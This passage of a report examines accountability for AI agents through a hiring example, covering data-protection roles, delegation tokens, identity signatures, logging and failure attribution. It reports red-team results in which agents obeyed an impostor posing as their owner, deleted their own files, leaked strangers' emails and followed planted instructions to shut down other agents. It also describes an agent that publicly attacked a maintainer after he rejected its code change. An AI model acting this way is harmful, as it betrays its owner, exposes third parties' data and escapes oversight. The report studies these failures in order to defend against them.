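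In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) applies the roles of controller and processor to the services that agents call. To assign these roles, it asks what the relationship between the two organisations would be if a person did the same work without an agent. The table pairs its main cases with examples from hiring.

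| What the agent does | Role of the other organisation | Example from hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Gets non-personal information, with nothing to link the request to a user | None | A calendar of public holidays |
| Sends personal data to a service that works on them for the employer's task | Processor | A hosted model that summarises applications |
| Runs as a service that another company provides | Processor | The vendor that hosts the hiring agent |
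| Obtains personal data from another organisation's records | Usually a separate controller | The background-check service |
| Sends personal data to another organisation | Depends on the underlying relationship | A pension fund that receives a new employee's details |

The background-check service does not fit neatly into one row, because the agent both sends it the candidate's details and obtains a record from it. The service is probably a controller if it decides which records to keep and how to match them. It would be closer to a processor if it only searched sources the employer chose, using a method the employer prescribed. Joint control is also possible, for example if the service and a group of employers designed a shared applicant database together.

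Whether the service is a processor or a separate controller under the GDPR affects what the companies must tell one another. If it is a processor, the employer must have a contract with it and can instruct it, for example, to compare dates of birth. If it is a separate controller, it has its own duty to keep data accurate, but the GDPR does not require the same kind of contract, so the employer could receive records for years without learning how the service matches them.

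In either case, the AEPD expects the employer to design and document its data flows, identify the third parties involved and record the role of each. The employer must also tell people about any new recipients of their data that result from using an agent. If it buys the whole agent as a service, it must also check the vendor's processors. Under Article 28, the vendor needs the employer's written authorisation before it brings in another processor. That authorisation can be general, but the vendor must then tell the employer about changes in advance so that the employer can object.

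Corrections are less likely to reach every company in the chain. Article 19 of the GDPR requires a controller that corrects or erases data to inform the organisations to which it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the candidate persuades the employer to remove the false record from her file, the employer may have to inform the vendor. But Article 19 doesn't require the employer to inform the service that supplied the record, so that service could supply the same false record when she applies for her next job.

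### Tools that an agent finds while it works

All these arrangements assume that the companies know about one another in advance, which may not be true when an agent chooses its own tools. For example, an agent may search a tool directory in the middle of a task, find a background-check service that nobody at the vendor has heard of, and send it a person's name. Schnurr notes that the vendor can hardly sign an agreement with such a service, and that the service may not know a high-risk system is using it. The open-source exemption seldom applies, because a website that is free to use is not normally under an open-source licence.

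It is uncertain whether Article 25(4) applies to this service. The words "used or integrated" seem broad enough to cover it, but Recital 88 refers to inputs that the provider has "incorporated" into its system, which suggests a deliberate choice by the provider. Schnurr recommends that a supplier should have duties only if it has a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system, and that suppliers should be free to exclude high-risk uses. This would limit the duties of companies that supply tools and models. CERRE's project received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, although CERRE says they bear no responsibility for the paper's contents.

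Schnurr's reading is nevertheless fair to a company that runs a public search service and cannot know who is using it. But a supplier's duties would then depend on whether the vendor had made a contract with it, so the least controlled tools would come with the least information. The vendor would still have its own duties. If it must know how a service matches names to show that its hiring agent is accurate, and it cannot find out, it would be sensible for the agent not to call that service.

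Article 2 of the AI Act covers providers and deployers outside the EU if the output of their systems is used in the EU, but it does not mention foreign suppliers of ordinary tools. A foreign service that runs a simple database may therefore have no duties to the vendor under the Act, despite Article 25(4)'s rule on written agreements. Under the GDPR, however, the employer normally needs a safeguard such as standard contractual clauses before the agent sends a candidate's details to a country that the EU has not recognised as providing adequate protection. There is no time to sign such clauses if the agent finds a foreign service and calls it within a second.

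The agent might accept the service's terms by itself. The AEPD warns that an agent could give consent or enter into contracts on a user's behalf, by mistake or because of an attack. Terms accepted this way would be a poor substitute for the agreement the Act requires, because standard website terms tend to limit what the operator promises and nobody at the vendor or the employer would have read them.

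The Act does not require a written agreement outside high-risk uses, even with a regular supplier. The candidate's assistant is probably not high-risk, so its provider can connect it to calendar and email services on whatever terms those services offer. Article 25(4) also does not cover the exchange between her assistant and the hiring agent, because neither company supplies anything to the other. If the assistant misreads a proposed time and declines the interview, no rule described here would have required the two providers to tell each other how their agents handle scheduling messages.

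### What standard terms and inventories could repair

Article 25(4) allows the AI Office to recommend voluntary model terms for contracts between providers and suppliers. Good terms would save each vendor from negotiating its own and would help small vendors most, since a large tool operator has little reason to answer a small customer's questions. They could specify what a data service should disclose about its matching method, require notice when that method changes, and require each supplier to obtain the same information from its own suppliers. Schnurr suggests they could also standardise checks by trusted third parties. But suppliers can refuse voluntary terms, and model terms do not create a contract between companies that have never dealt with each other.

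Another proposal is a component inventory, a list of everything a product contains or depends on. Software engineers call this a bill of materials, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require one for many digital products. An inventory of the hiring agent would list its model, calendar service and background-check service. If a supplier announced a fault, the employer could see at once whether it was affected. The employer could also use the inventory as a basis for the record of data flows that the AEPD expects. The inventory would show that the background-check service matches on names alone only if someone had entered that fact, and an inventory made at release would omit any tool the agent found later.

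The simplest solution is to limit which services the agent can choose. The AEPD recommends service catalogues, whitelists and limits on accessible services. With a whitelist, the agent can call only services that someone has examined, and the vendor or employer can require a contract before listing a service. The agent loses some of the flexibility that makes agents attractive, but the loss seems small for a hiring agent, because an employer needs few background-check services and has good reason to know each of them.

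### What developers publish in practice

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what developers disclose. It covers 30 products, selected from 95 candidates, that were publicly available, could perform general-purpose tasks, could act with little supervision, and met a test of public interest, market value or developer prominence. Twelve were chat applications with tools, five worked through a browser or on a device, and thirteen were platforms for automating business tasks. For each product, the researchers filled in 45 fields from public documents, websites and demonstrations as of 31 December 2025, and a second researcher reviewed every entry. Developers had four weeks to correct the results, but only four developers offered substantive comments. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), used different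 criteria and covered more systems in less detail, so its figures are not directly comparable.

Staufer and colleagues looked at eight safety fields for each of 30 products and found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries. Developers of 25 products disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 products had no information about third-party testing. Only four products (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had a system card for the agent itself, though a case study in the same paper mentions only two. Whether a card covers the agent or only its model matters to a buyer, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and instructions. Nine products had published results on capability tests, so some developers test their agents and publish capability results but not safety results.

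The researchers found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is AI for 21 of the 30 products. Their summary, that most agents do not disclose their nature, slightly overstates this finding, because an agent may do something its developer has not documented. Business platforms generally left disclosure to their customers. The developers of only seven products published both a stable user-agent string, the text by which software identifies itself to a website, and the internet addresses the agent uses. Six products explicitly used strings resembling those of the Chrome browser, together with home or local addresses, so a tool operator could easily mistake their requests for a person's. One product, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically.

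These figures cover only public information, and a vendor may give paying customers much more under a confidentiality agreement. They also predate August 2026, when Article 50 began to apply, which should have changed some disclosure practices. Even so, they suggest that a company without a contract, such as the operator of a tool that an agent finds at run time, would often learn very little. Such encounters may be common, because 20 of the 30 products supported the Model Context Protocol.

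The Index excludes products made for a single field, so it would not cover a specialist hiring agent like the vendor's. But an employer could build its own hiring agent on one of the business platforms the Index does cover. These platforms had the largest share of missing safety information, at 69 of 104 entries. An outside firm had done penetration testing on one of them, HubSpot's Breeze, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built on such a platform as a joint product in which neither company can fully see or control the other's contribution. An employer that built its hiring agent this way would probably be the provider, and would have to obtain the missing information from both the platform and the background-check service.

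## How can an agent prove who it is and who sent it?

The hiring agent's request for a record reaches the background-check service as a message from a computer on the internet. Before answering, the service may require proof of which software is calling, who its principal is, and what the principal allows it to do. These are easy to confuse because a single password or access key is often treated as proof of all three. But the hiring agent could prove that it is the vendor's software without proving that this employer sent it or allows it to look up people's records.

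| Claim | What the background-check service wants to know | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the software | Is this really the vendor's hiring agent? | Signed web requests and signed agent descriptions |
| Identity of the principal | Which employer does it act for? | Access tokens that name both the principal and the agent |
| Authority | May it ask for this record? | Permissions in the access token, and signed mandates for particular transactions |

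### Proving which software is calling

The user-agent string that software sends to a website proves little, because any program can copy it. A digital signature is much harder to fake. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce one. HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard from 2024 also known as RFC 9421, applies this method to web requests:

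1. The agent's software chooses which parts of the request to protect, such as the name of the site and the type of request.
2. It arranges these parts in a fixed format, usually adds the time and an identifier for its key, and signs the result.
3. It sends the request with two extra headers. One lists the protected parts and the other contains the signature.
4. The site rebuilds the same text from the request it received and checks the signature with the public key. The check fails if anyone has changed a protected part on the way.

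RFC 9421 does not specify how the site finds the right public key. Web Bot Auth, a project at the Internet Engineering Task Force (the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards), has a draft design for bots and agents in which the request includes the address of a directory where the agent's provider publishes its keys. A site that knows the provider's domain can then recognise the agent on its first request, even if the two companies have never exchanged passwords.

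The signature shows only that someone with the vendor's key sent the request. If the vendor uses one key for all its customers, the background-check service cannot tell from the signature which employer is asking. Anyone can also register a domain and publish a key there, so a valid signature from an unknown domain does little more than help the service recognize a party that has called before.

Under Agent2Agent, an agent publishes a description called an Agent Card, which lists its name, address, skills and accepted login methods. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) explains that a card can also declare extensions to the protocol, so other agents can check which extra features the agent supports before sending it a task. The provider can sign the card so that others can detect changes to it, but a signature doesn't prove that the description is true. For example, a background-check agent's card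 could advertise "verified identity matching" when the agent compares only names. *Pramāṇa* treats an agent's own statement of its capabilities as weakly grounded and a third party's test of them as strongly grounded.

### How authority passes from the employer to a sub-agent

An Agent Card tells other agents how to log in, and the login uses ordinary web methods. The most common is OAuth, a standard that lets people give a program limited access to an account without sharing their password. An authorisation server, which the employer might run, issues the program an access token, a piece of data that the program sends with each request.

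OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693), a 2020 extension to OAuth, covers cases in which one service acts for another. It predates today's AI agents but suits them well because it separates delegation from impersonation. A delegation token names the employer as the subject and the agent as the actor, whereas an impersonation token names only the employer, so the background-check service cannot tell the agent from the employer.

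Suppose the employer's server gives the hiring agent a token with four permissions: to read applications, search background records, schedule interviews and send messages. The hiring agent wants another company's sub-agent to obtain a background record. The exchange could work like this:

1. The sub-agent gives the hiring agent a token that proves the sub-agent's identity.
2. The hiring agent sends this token and its own to the employer's server, and asks for permission to search records at the background-check service.
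3. The server checks both tokens and the employer's policy on delegation. It then issues a new token with that one permission and a short life.
4. The hiring agent passes the new token to the sub-agent, which presents it to the background-check service.

The new token would contain something like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "employer-authorisation-server",
  "aud": "background-check-service",
  "sub": "employer",
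  "scope": "records.search",
  "exp": 1796119500,
  "act": {
    "sub": "checking-sub-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "hiring-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The first two lines identify the server that issued the token and the service that may accept it. The "sub" claim identifies the subject, "scope" lists the permissions, and "exp" gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. The outer "act" claim identifies the sub-agent as the current actor, and the "act" claim nested inside it identifies the hiring agent, which handed over the task. If the sub-agent delegated the search again, the next token would have a third "act" claim.

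Each hand-over should only narrow the permissions. If P₀ is the set of things the employer may do, P₁ what it allows the hiring agent and P₂ what the sub-agent receives, then P₂ ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₀ must hold, meaning that every permission in a later set is also in the one before it. Likewise, a later token should not expire after the one before it. A sub-agent with the token above could not email a rejection, even if hidden text in a CV tricked it into trying, because the token includes no permission to send messages and the email service would refuse the request. Under RFC 8693, an agent can ask for fewer permissions but the server decides which to grant, so the employer has to set up its server to enforce these limits.

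This works because the limit is outside the language model. Nannini and colleagues list "privilege minimization outside the generative model" among the cybersecurity challenges specific to agents. A model may ignore an instruction not to send rejections, or an attacker may persuade it to, but neither the model nor the attacker can add a permission to a token that the server has signed.

RFC 8693 treats earlier actors as "informational only". When the background-check service decides whether to grant access, it must consider only the token's main claims and the current actor, which is the sub-agent, and disregard the hiring agent in the nested claim. The sub-agent is making the request, so the service can ask it to prove its identity, while the hiring agent takes no part. If the service gave the sub-agent extra access because it trusted the hiring agent, the sub-agent would gain powers that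 nobody had delegated to it, and the narrowing rule would fail. However, a service that follows the standard also cannot refuse access because it distrusts an earlier agent. The employer's server has to make that judgement when it issues the token. Investigators can still use the nested names by comparing them with the companies' logs.

Two weaknesses remain. Anyone who steals an ordinary access token can use it until it expires, although extensions to OAuth can tie a token to a key that the thief would also need. The background-check service also needs a reason to trust the employer's server. Regular business partners can arrange this in advance, but a tool that an agent finds during a task will probably have no record of the server.

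South, Marro and colleagues adapt these standards to agents in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). They propose one token for the user's identity, another for the agent's identity and properties, and a third that records what the user has delegated to the agent. They also suggest turning permissions written in everyday language into precise access rules that people can review. With these tokens, the candidate's assistant could show the hiring agent that a real applicant had authorised it to arrange an interview. The employer would still have to decide whom to trust to confirm her identity.

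### What a valid token leaves open

A valid token doesn't show whether the service found the right person. Every token in the hiring example could be valid, and the candidate would still be rejected because of another man's record. The employer authorised the hiring agent, the hiring agent delegated the search, and the sub-agent searched only where it was allowed to.

A valid token also does not show that the principal wanted a particular action. The hiring agent's permission to send messages covers both invitations and rejections. The employer could split this into two permissions and withhold the one for rejections, but most permissions still cover many actions, and the token cannot show which of them a recruiter would have approved.

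Payment companies have a strong reason to solve this problem, because customers dispute purchases they did not intend. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed statements called mandates. If the customer is present, the agent assembles a purchase and she signs a mandate for those items at that price. If she is away, the agent relies on a mandate she signed earlier that sets conditions such as a price limit. The merchant can keep the mandate as evidence of what she approved.

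A recruiter could sign a similar mandate for each rejection. This would be good evidence that the employer wanted that rejection, but it would take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. Signing a mandate in advance would be quicker, but it would provide weaker evidence. If the mandate told the agent to reject applicants with a fraud conviction, the agent would treat the other man's record as meeting that condition, even though the employer had approved only the rule and not its use on the wrong person.

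### When an agent obeys the wrong person

An agent also has to work out whose instructions to follow. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested this with six agents built on OpenClaw, open-source software for running a personal AI agent. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, its own virtual computer and access to the chat service Discord, and the researchers encouraged the agents to set up email accounts. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, often trying to mislead or break them.

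In one test, a researcher changed their Discord display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent noticed that the account's permanent ID did not match and refused to cooperate. The researcher then used the same false name to open a new private channel, where the agent could not see the earlier conversation and accepted the impostor as its owner. On the impostor's instructions, it deleted its memory and settings files, changed its name and reassigned administrative access. Checking the permanent ID in every channel would have prevented this, but Shapira and colleagues note that this fix depends on the platform and is harder for agents that work across many services.

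The agents also ran commands and transferred files for people who were not their owners, even when no one used a false identity. They refused mainly when a request looked obviously suspicious. One agent gave a researcher a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, after he said that time was short. When he asked for the contents, it sent the text of nine emails that had nothing to do with him. Another agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number but then forwarded the whole email that contained it.

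Better credentials would not have stopped the email disclosures, because the agent had legitimate access to the mailbox and the email service would have received a properly authorised request. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with real authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. To prevent it, the agent's software would need to link each request to the person who made it and check that person's permissions before reading the mailbox. In the hiring example, a candidate who emailed the agent to ask for the other applicants' details should receive only what she would be allowed to retrieve from the employer's database herself.

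An attacker can also control an agent without giving it direct orders. One researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and to store a link to the document in its memory. The researcher, who could still edit the document, later added "holidays" with instructions for each. Following these instructions, the agent tried to shut down other agents, removed people from the server and shared the altered constitution with other agents. If the version the agent first accepted had been signed, and the agent's software had checked the signature, the change would have been detected.

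These results show that such failures can happen, but not how often, because Shapira and colleagues looked for individual counterexamples and did not estimate failure rates. They gave the agents unrestricted access to their computers' command lines, which a cautious company would not do, and the software was at an early stage. Some attacks also failed, such as when an agent refused to help forge emails. A commercial hiring agent might have much tighter controls, but its vendor should test it against impostors and ordinary-looking requests from strangers, not just obvious attacks.

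### Must a shopping agent identify itself to a website?

Signed requests let an honest agent identify itself, but the company behind it may not want it to. *Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity whose assistant can shop on Amazon for a logged-in customer. According to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*, the browser runs on the customer's computer. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

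Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it did not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use its store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon also claims that Perplexity disguised the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. Each company has a commercial interest in whether Amazon can identify the assistant. Amazon cites security risks to its customers, while Perplexity replies that agents "don't have eyeballs" to see Amazon's advertising, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

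Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against accessing computers without authorisation, and a similar Californian law. A federal judge granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity in March 2026, but stays during the appeal stopped it from taking effect, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) explains. The digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, the browser maker Mozilla and others supported Perplexity on appeal in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026).

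On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the injunction. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's reasoning that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Only a person can "access" a computer under the Act, and the court found that the customer, not Perplexity, had done so. It also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal liability.

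The court limited its ruling to the meaning of "access" on the facts before it, so it did not decide that agents may hide what they are. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon could therefore require agents to identify themselves as a condition of using the store. But those terms bind its customers, and a customer may not know what information her browser sends Amazon. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the ruling leaves users legally. It would be unfair to hold a customer responsible for a technical choice that Perplexity made and that she could not see.

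Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, arguing that the tool was "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon then filed an amended complaint. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that the complaint relies more on contract law than hacking law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

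Perplexity asked the trial court to dismiss the new complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). The latest ruling, reported on 1 December, removed parts of the suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Amazon still has to prove those claims. The Ninth Circuit relied partly on the fact that Comet worked through the customer's own computer, so its reasoning would be harder to apply to an assistant that contacted Amazon from Perplexity's servers.

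Amazon has also acted outside court, blocking Meta's AI assistant, Muse, in September after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Constantin reports Amazon's complaints that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse cannot see people's passwords. The block suggests that a large site can sometimes recognise an agent that does not identify itself. A small tool operator may lack the staff or data to do the same, so it has more to gain from reliable identification.

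Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison has some force, because a site's operator needs to know what is accessing the site to investigate fraud or refuse a dangerous agent. But identification also makes it easy for the operator to shut out a competitor. A duty to identify would be easier to defend if it came with limits on a dominant site's reasons for refusing access.

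### An agent whose operator nobody could identify

Some agents have no well-known company behind them. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a code change to Matplotlib, a popular open-source charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the project wanted human contributors for that kind of task. The agent then published a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of prejudice. Shambaugh, who described the episode on his own blog, could see the agent's account but not who ran the agent. Someone who claimed to be the operator later contacted him anonymously and denied telling the agent to write the post.

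Shambaugh needed a way to reach a person who could stop the agent and take responsibility for it. A signed request would not have given him that, because people who run an agent on their own computer can create their own keys. The signature might have shown only that the code change and the blog post came from the same unknown source. A duty to name the principal, such as the one in the Article 50 guidelines, helps in such a case only if someone can check the name.

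Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose a broader kind of identifier in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). Each running instance of an AI system would have its own ID, which people and organisations dealing with it could use to look up information such as how the system behaves and whether it has caused incidents. An ID for the instance is more useful than one for the product, because thousands of people may run the same software with different instructions. But operators who want to stay hidden may avoid registering, so platforms would have to refuse or restrict unregistered agents, and would need a way to tell them from people.

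### The privacy objection and the replies to it

An identifier that lets a victim find an agent's operator can also let companies track that operator. If the candidate's assistant used one permanent ID for everything, employers could compare records to find out where else she had applied. Her current employer might recognise the ID and learn that she was planning to leave. This could happen even if the ID did not contain her name, because a single email linking it to her would reveal that the rest of the activity was hers.

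Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) describe the same tension in traceability more generally in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, their report on a three-day workshop with thirty experts in Valencia. Recording user identifiers and details of interactions helps investigators find the source of an error, but it can become surveillance, and others with access to the data may use it for new purposes. Their suggested remedies include selective disclosure, separate layers of records, and access based on a person's role. They propose judging any such system by whether people can answer the questions they are entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal data.

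Agent identifiers can be designed to limit what they reveal about users. If a website only needs to identify the software calling it, it can accept the provider's signature without receiving any information about the user. An assistant can use a different ID with each employer so that employers cannot match their records. With selective disclosure, it could prove that it acts for the person who submitted a particular job application without revealing her other credentials. Where a user must be traceable after serious harm, the provider could keep a record linking the ID to her name and disclose it only through a legal process.

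These measures answer much of the objection, but they have drawbacks. Separate IDs make it harder for sites to recognise an agent that has caused trouble elsewhere. A provider that holds the link to the user's name can see everything the sites cannot, and a data breach could expose that information. People who run their own agents have no provider to vouch for them, so strict rules could push them towards large companies. It therefore seems better to make the proof required depend on the action. An agent that reads a public job advert shouldn't need an ID, while one that requests a stranger's background record should have to show who sent it and why.

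### NIST's work on agent identity

Most of these methods will be useful across companies only if enough companies adopt the same ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 and, as Shapira and colleagues note, made agent identity, authorisation and security priority areas. That month, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents, with comments due by 2 April. The paper proposed a project to show how organisations could apply existing standards, including OAuth, to agents.

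In spring 2026, NIST was still consulting on agent identity and had not finished a standard. A demonstration project could show the employer and the vendor how to set up tokens like the one above, but it would not require the background-check service to ask for them, because companies outside government can generally choose whether to follow NIST's guidance.

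## What records would show who did what?

An access token can show that the employer allowed a search for background records, but not what the service sent back or what the hiring agent did with it. An investigator needs logs for that, the records that software writes automatically as it runs. Each company in an action chain keeps its own logs, if it keeps any. The hiring example went wrong where the service's log stops and the vendor's starts, so neither log alone would explain the rejection.

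### The duty to keep logs

Article 12 of the AI Act requires that high-risk systems can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and the deployer monitor the system in use. The Act sets minimum log contents, such as the period of each use and the people who verified a match, only for remote biometric identification. The vendor of a hiring agent therefore has to work out which events to log. Leaving out tool calls would be hard to justify, because the agent could obviously harm someone by acting on a wrong answer from a tool.

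Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs, and Article 26(6) requires deployers to do so too. They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. If the vendor hosts the agent, the vendor may hold the whole log while the employer has only the messages its recruiters received. Neither company has to obtain the background-check service's log, and a service that runs an ordinary database has no duty under Article 12 to keep one.

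For recruitment, these duties start on 2 December 2027. Keeping logs for six months may not be long enough for the candidate. Suppose she waits four months before asking for her data, and the employer takes the three months that the GDPR allows for complex requests. By the time she sees the false record, the vendor may have deleted the log of how its agent used that record. Vendors and employers would do better to keep hiring logs for as long as applicants can bring claims.

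Technical standards are supposed to add the missing detail. When Nannini and colleagues surveyed them in April 2026, two were still drafts: ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1, a European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. The European draft had not reached public enquiry in early 2026, and the European standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of the year. Following such standards is voluntary, but if the EU cites one in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements.

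### What a useful entry contains

A useful entry lets someone outside the company understand a step without asking the people who built the system. An entry for the background search might look like this.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Actor | The hiring agent, with the versions of its software and model |
| Principal | The employer |
| Tool | Record search at the background-check service |
| Input | The candidate's name and date of birth |
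| Output | A fraud conviction under the same name, with no date of birth |
| Authorisation | A reference to the access token that permits record searches |
| Time | 1 December 2026, 10:02:13 UTC |
| Result | Search completed; record attached to the candidate's application |

The authorisation field should contain only a reference, so that nobody can steal a working token from the log. The result field should contain more than a technical status, because the search "succeeded" in the sense that the service replied. A log that recorded only success or failure would make the episode look normal.

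An agent's input often explains its mistake, so saving only its output can leave out the cause. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded the agent's full input, its response and its raw exchanges with tools at each step, along with every agent's instructions and the design of the whole system. They also examined 184 failures from an older collection that held only outputs, and judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of them.

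### Joining the logs of several companies

The vendor's log may hold thousands of searches, and so may the service's. To match the right entries, both companies need a shared trace identifier, a number that travels with the task. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, has a common format for this called Trace Context. It would work as follows:

1. The hiring agent's software creates a long random number, the trace identifier, when it starts on the application. It also gives each step a shorter identifier of its own.
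2. When the agent calls the background-check service, it sends the trace identifier and the identifier of the calling step.
3. The service writes both into its log, adds an identifier for its own step, and passes the trace identifier to any data supplier it calls.
4. An investigator collects every entry with that trace identifier and uses the step identifiers to work out which step led to which.

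The step identifiers make the order clear even if the companies' clocks differ by a few seconds. However, the method works only if every company records the identifiers and passes them on. Trace Context allows a service to start a new trace when a request arrives from outside, which can protect its internal systems. If the service does this without recording the old identifier, the investigator loses the link. The identifier also does not prove who wrote an entry, because anyone who has seen it can copy it.

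### Detecting changes to a log

A company that expects a complaint has a reason to alter its log. A hash chain can reveal such changes. It uses a hash function H, which turns any data into a short value of fixed length. The same data always give the same value, and in practice nobody can find different data that produce it. For each entry e(i), the software calculates

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

where h(i−1) is the value for the previous entry and h(0) is an agreed starting value. Each value therefore depends on every earlier entry. Take three entries from the vendor's log:

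- e(1): the hiring agent asks the service for the candidate's record.
- e(2): the service returns a record and reports a match on name only.
- e(3): the hiring agent emails a rejection.

The software calculates h(1) from h(0) and e(1), h(2) from h(1) and e(2), and h(3) from h(2) and e(3). If the vendor sends h(3) to an outside custodian the same evening, anyone who later receives the log can repeat the calculation and compare the last value with the custodian's copy.

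| What happened | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| The vendor later changes "name only" in e(2) to "name and date of birth" | h(2) changes, and so does h(3): mismatch |
| The vendor deletes e(2) | The calculation now combines e(3) with h(1): mismatch |
| The vendor deletes e(3) | The chain ends at h(2): mismatch with the custodian's h(3) |
| The agent made a second search that its software never logged | Match |
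| The service reported a date-of-birth match that it had not made, and the software logged that report | Match |

Without the custodian's copy, the vendor could change e(2), recalculate h(2) and h(3), and present a log that passes every check. The vendor could also make changes before the first deposit, so frequent deposits leave less time for tampering.

The last two rows show the method's limits. A hash chain covers only what the software recorded, so the three entries produce a valid h(3) even if an unrecorded second search had cleared the candidate. The service's log might reveal that search, because it should contain another entry with the same trace identifier. The chain also doesn't test whether an entry is true. If the vendor's software wrongly recorded that the conviction belonged to the candidate, the chain would preserve that false entry exactly.

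### When the background-check service withholds its log

Suppose the candidate complains, and the employer and the vendor hand over their logs, but the service refuses because its matching method is a trade secret. An investigator can still see from the vendor's log that the agent sent her name and date of birth and that the service returned a conviction with no date of birth. The missing date gave the agent a reason to doubt the record, but it sent the rejection seven seconds later without any further check, and no recruiter looked at the record.

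The vendor's log does not show what happened inside the service. The service may have ignored the date of birth, or found several people with that name and picked one. Its data supplier may already have merged two people's files. The candidate can prove that the record is wrong, but nobody outside the service can tell which of these mistakes produced it. Because only the vendor's mistakes are visible, an investigator may blame the wrong company or assume without evidence that the service worked correctly.

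A service can sign its replies with HTTP Message Signatures, the same method an agent can use to sign its requests. If the vendor keeps the signed replies, the service cannot later deny what it sent. The written agreement that Article 25(4) will require could provide for signed replies, a statement of which details matched, and access to the relevant log entries after a complaint. Without such an agreement, the candidate may need a court to order disclosure.

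Chen and colleagues provide the closest experimental evidence on how missing records affect the search for the source of a failure. They collected 220 failures from three agent systems and asked AI models to find the agent and the step responsible. With full traces, their main method named the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. Without the inputs and the background information about the system, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. The experiment removed this information from the whole trace but kept every output, whereas the withheld log would remove everything about one participant. The results still suggest that gaps hinder finding the exact mistake more than finding the agent that made it.

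### How well can models find the decisive step?

Even with full logs, finding the mistake takes a lot of work. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first large test of whether AI models could do it. The dataset, Who&When, contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems, most of which an algorithm assembled for a particular question. Three experts spent about 84 hours marking the responsible agent and the "decisive error" in each log, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial annotations and settled these by discussion. The best automated method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%.

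Newer methods do much better on the same logs. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps how each step uses earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps forwards and backwards. With the model GLM-5.2, this method identified the right agent in 72.3% of the 184 cases and the right step in 52.7%. The step it picked was within three steps of the marked error in 71.7% of cases, so a person who read a few steps on either side would often find the error.

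Stronger models account for some of the progress. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, prompted recent models without a special method. Claude Opus 5 found the right step in 50.8% of the shorter Who&When logs and 35.7% of the longer ones. These percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 and 28 logs, so small differences between models mean little.

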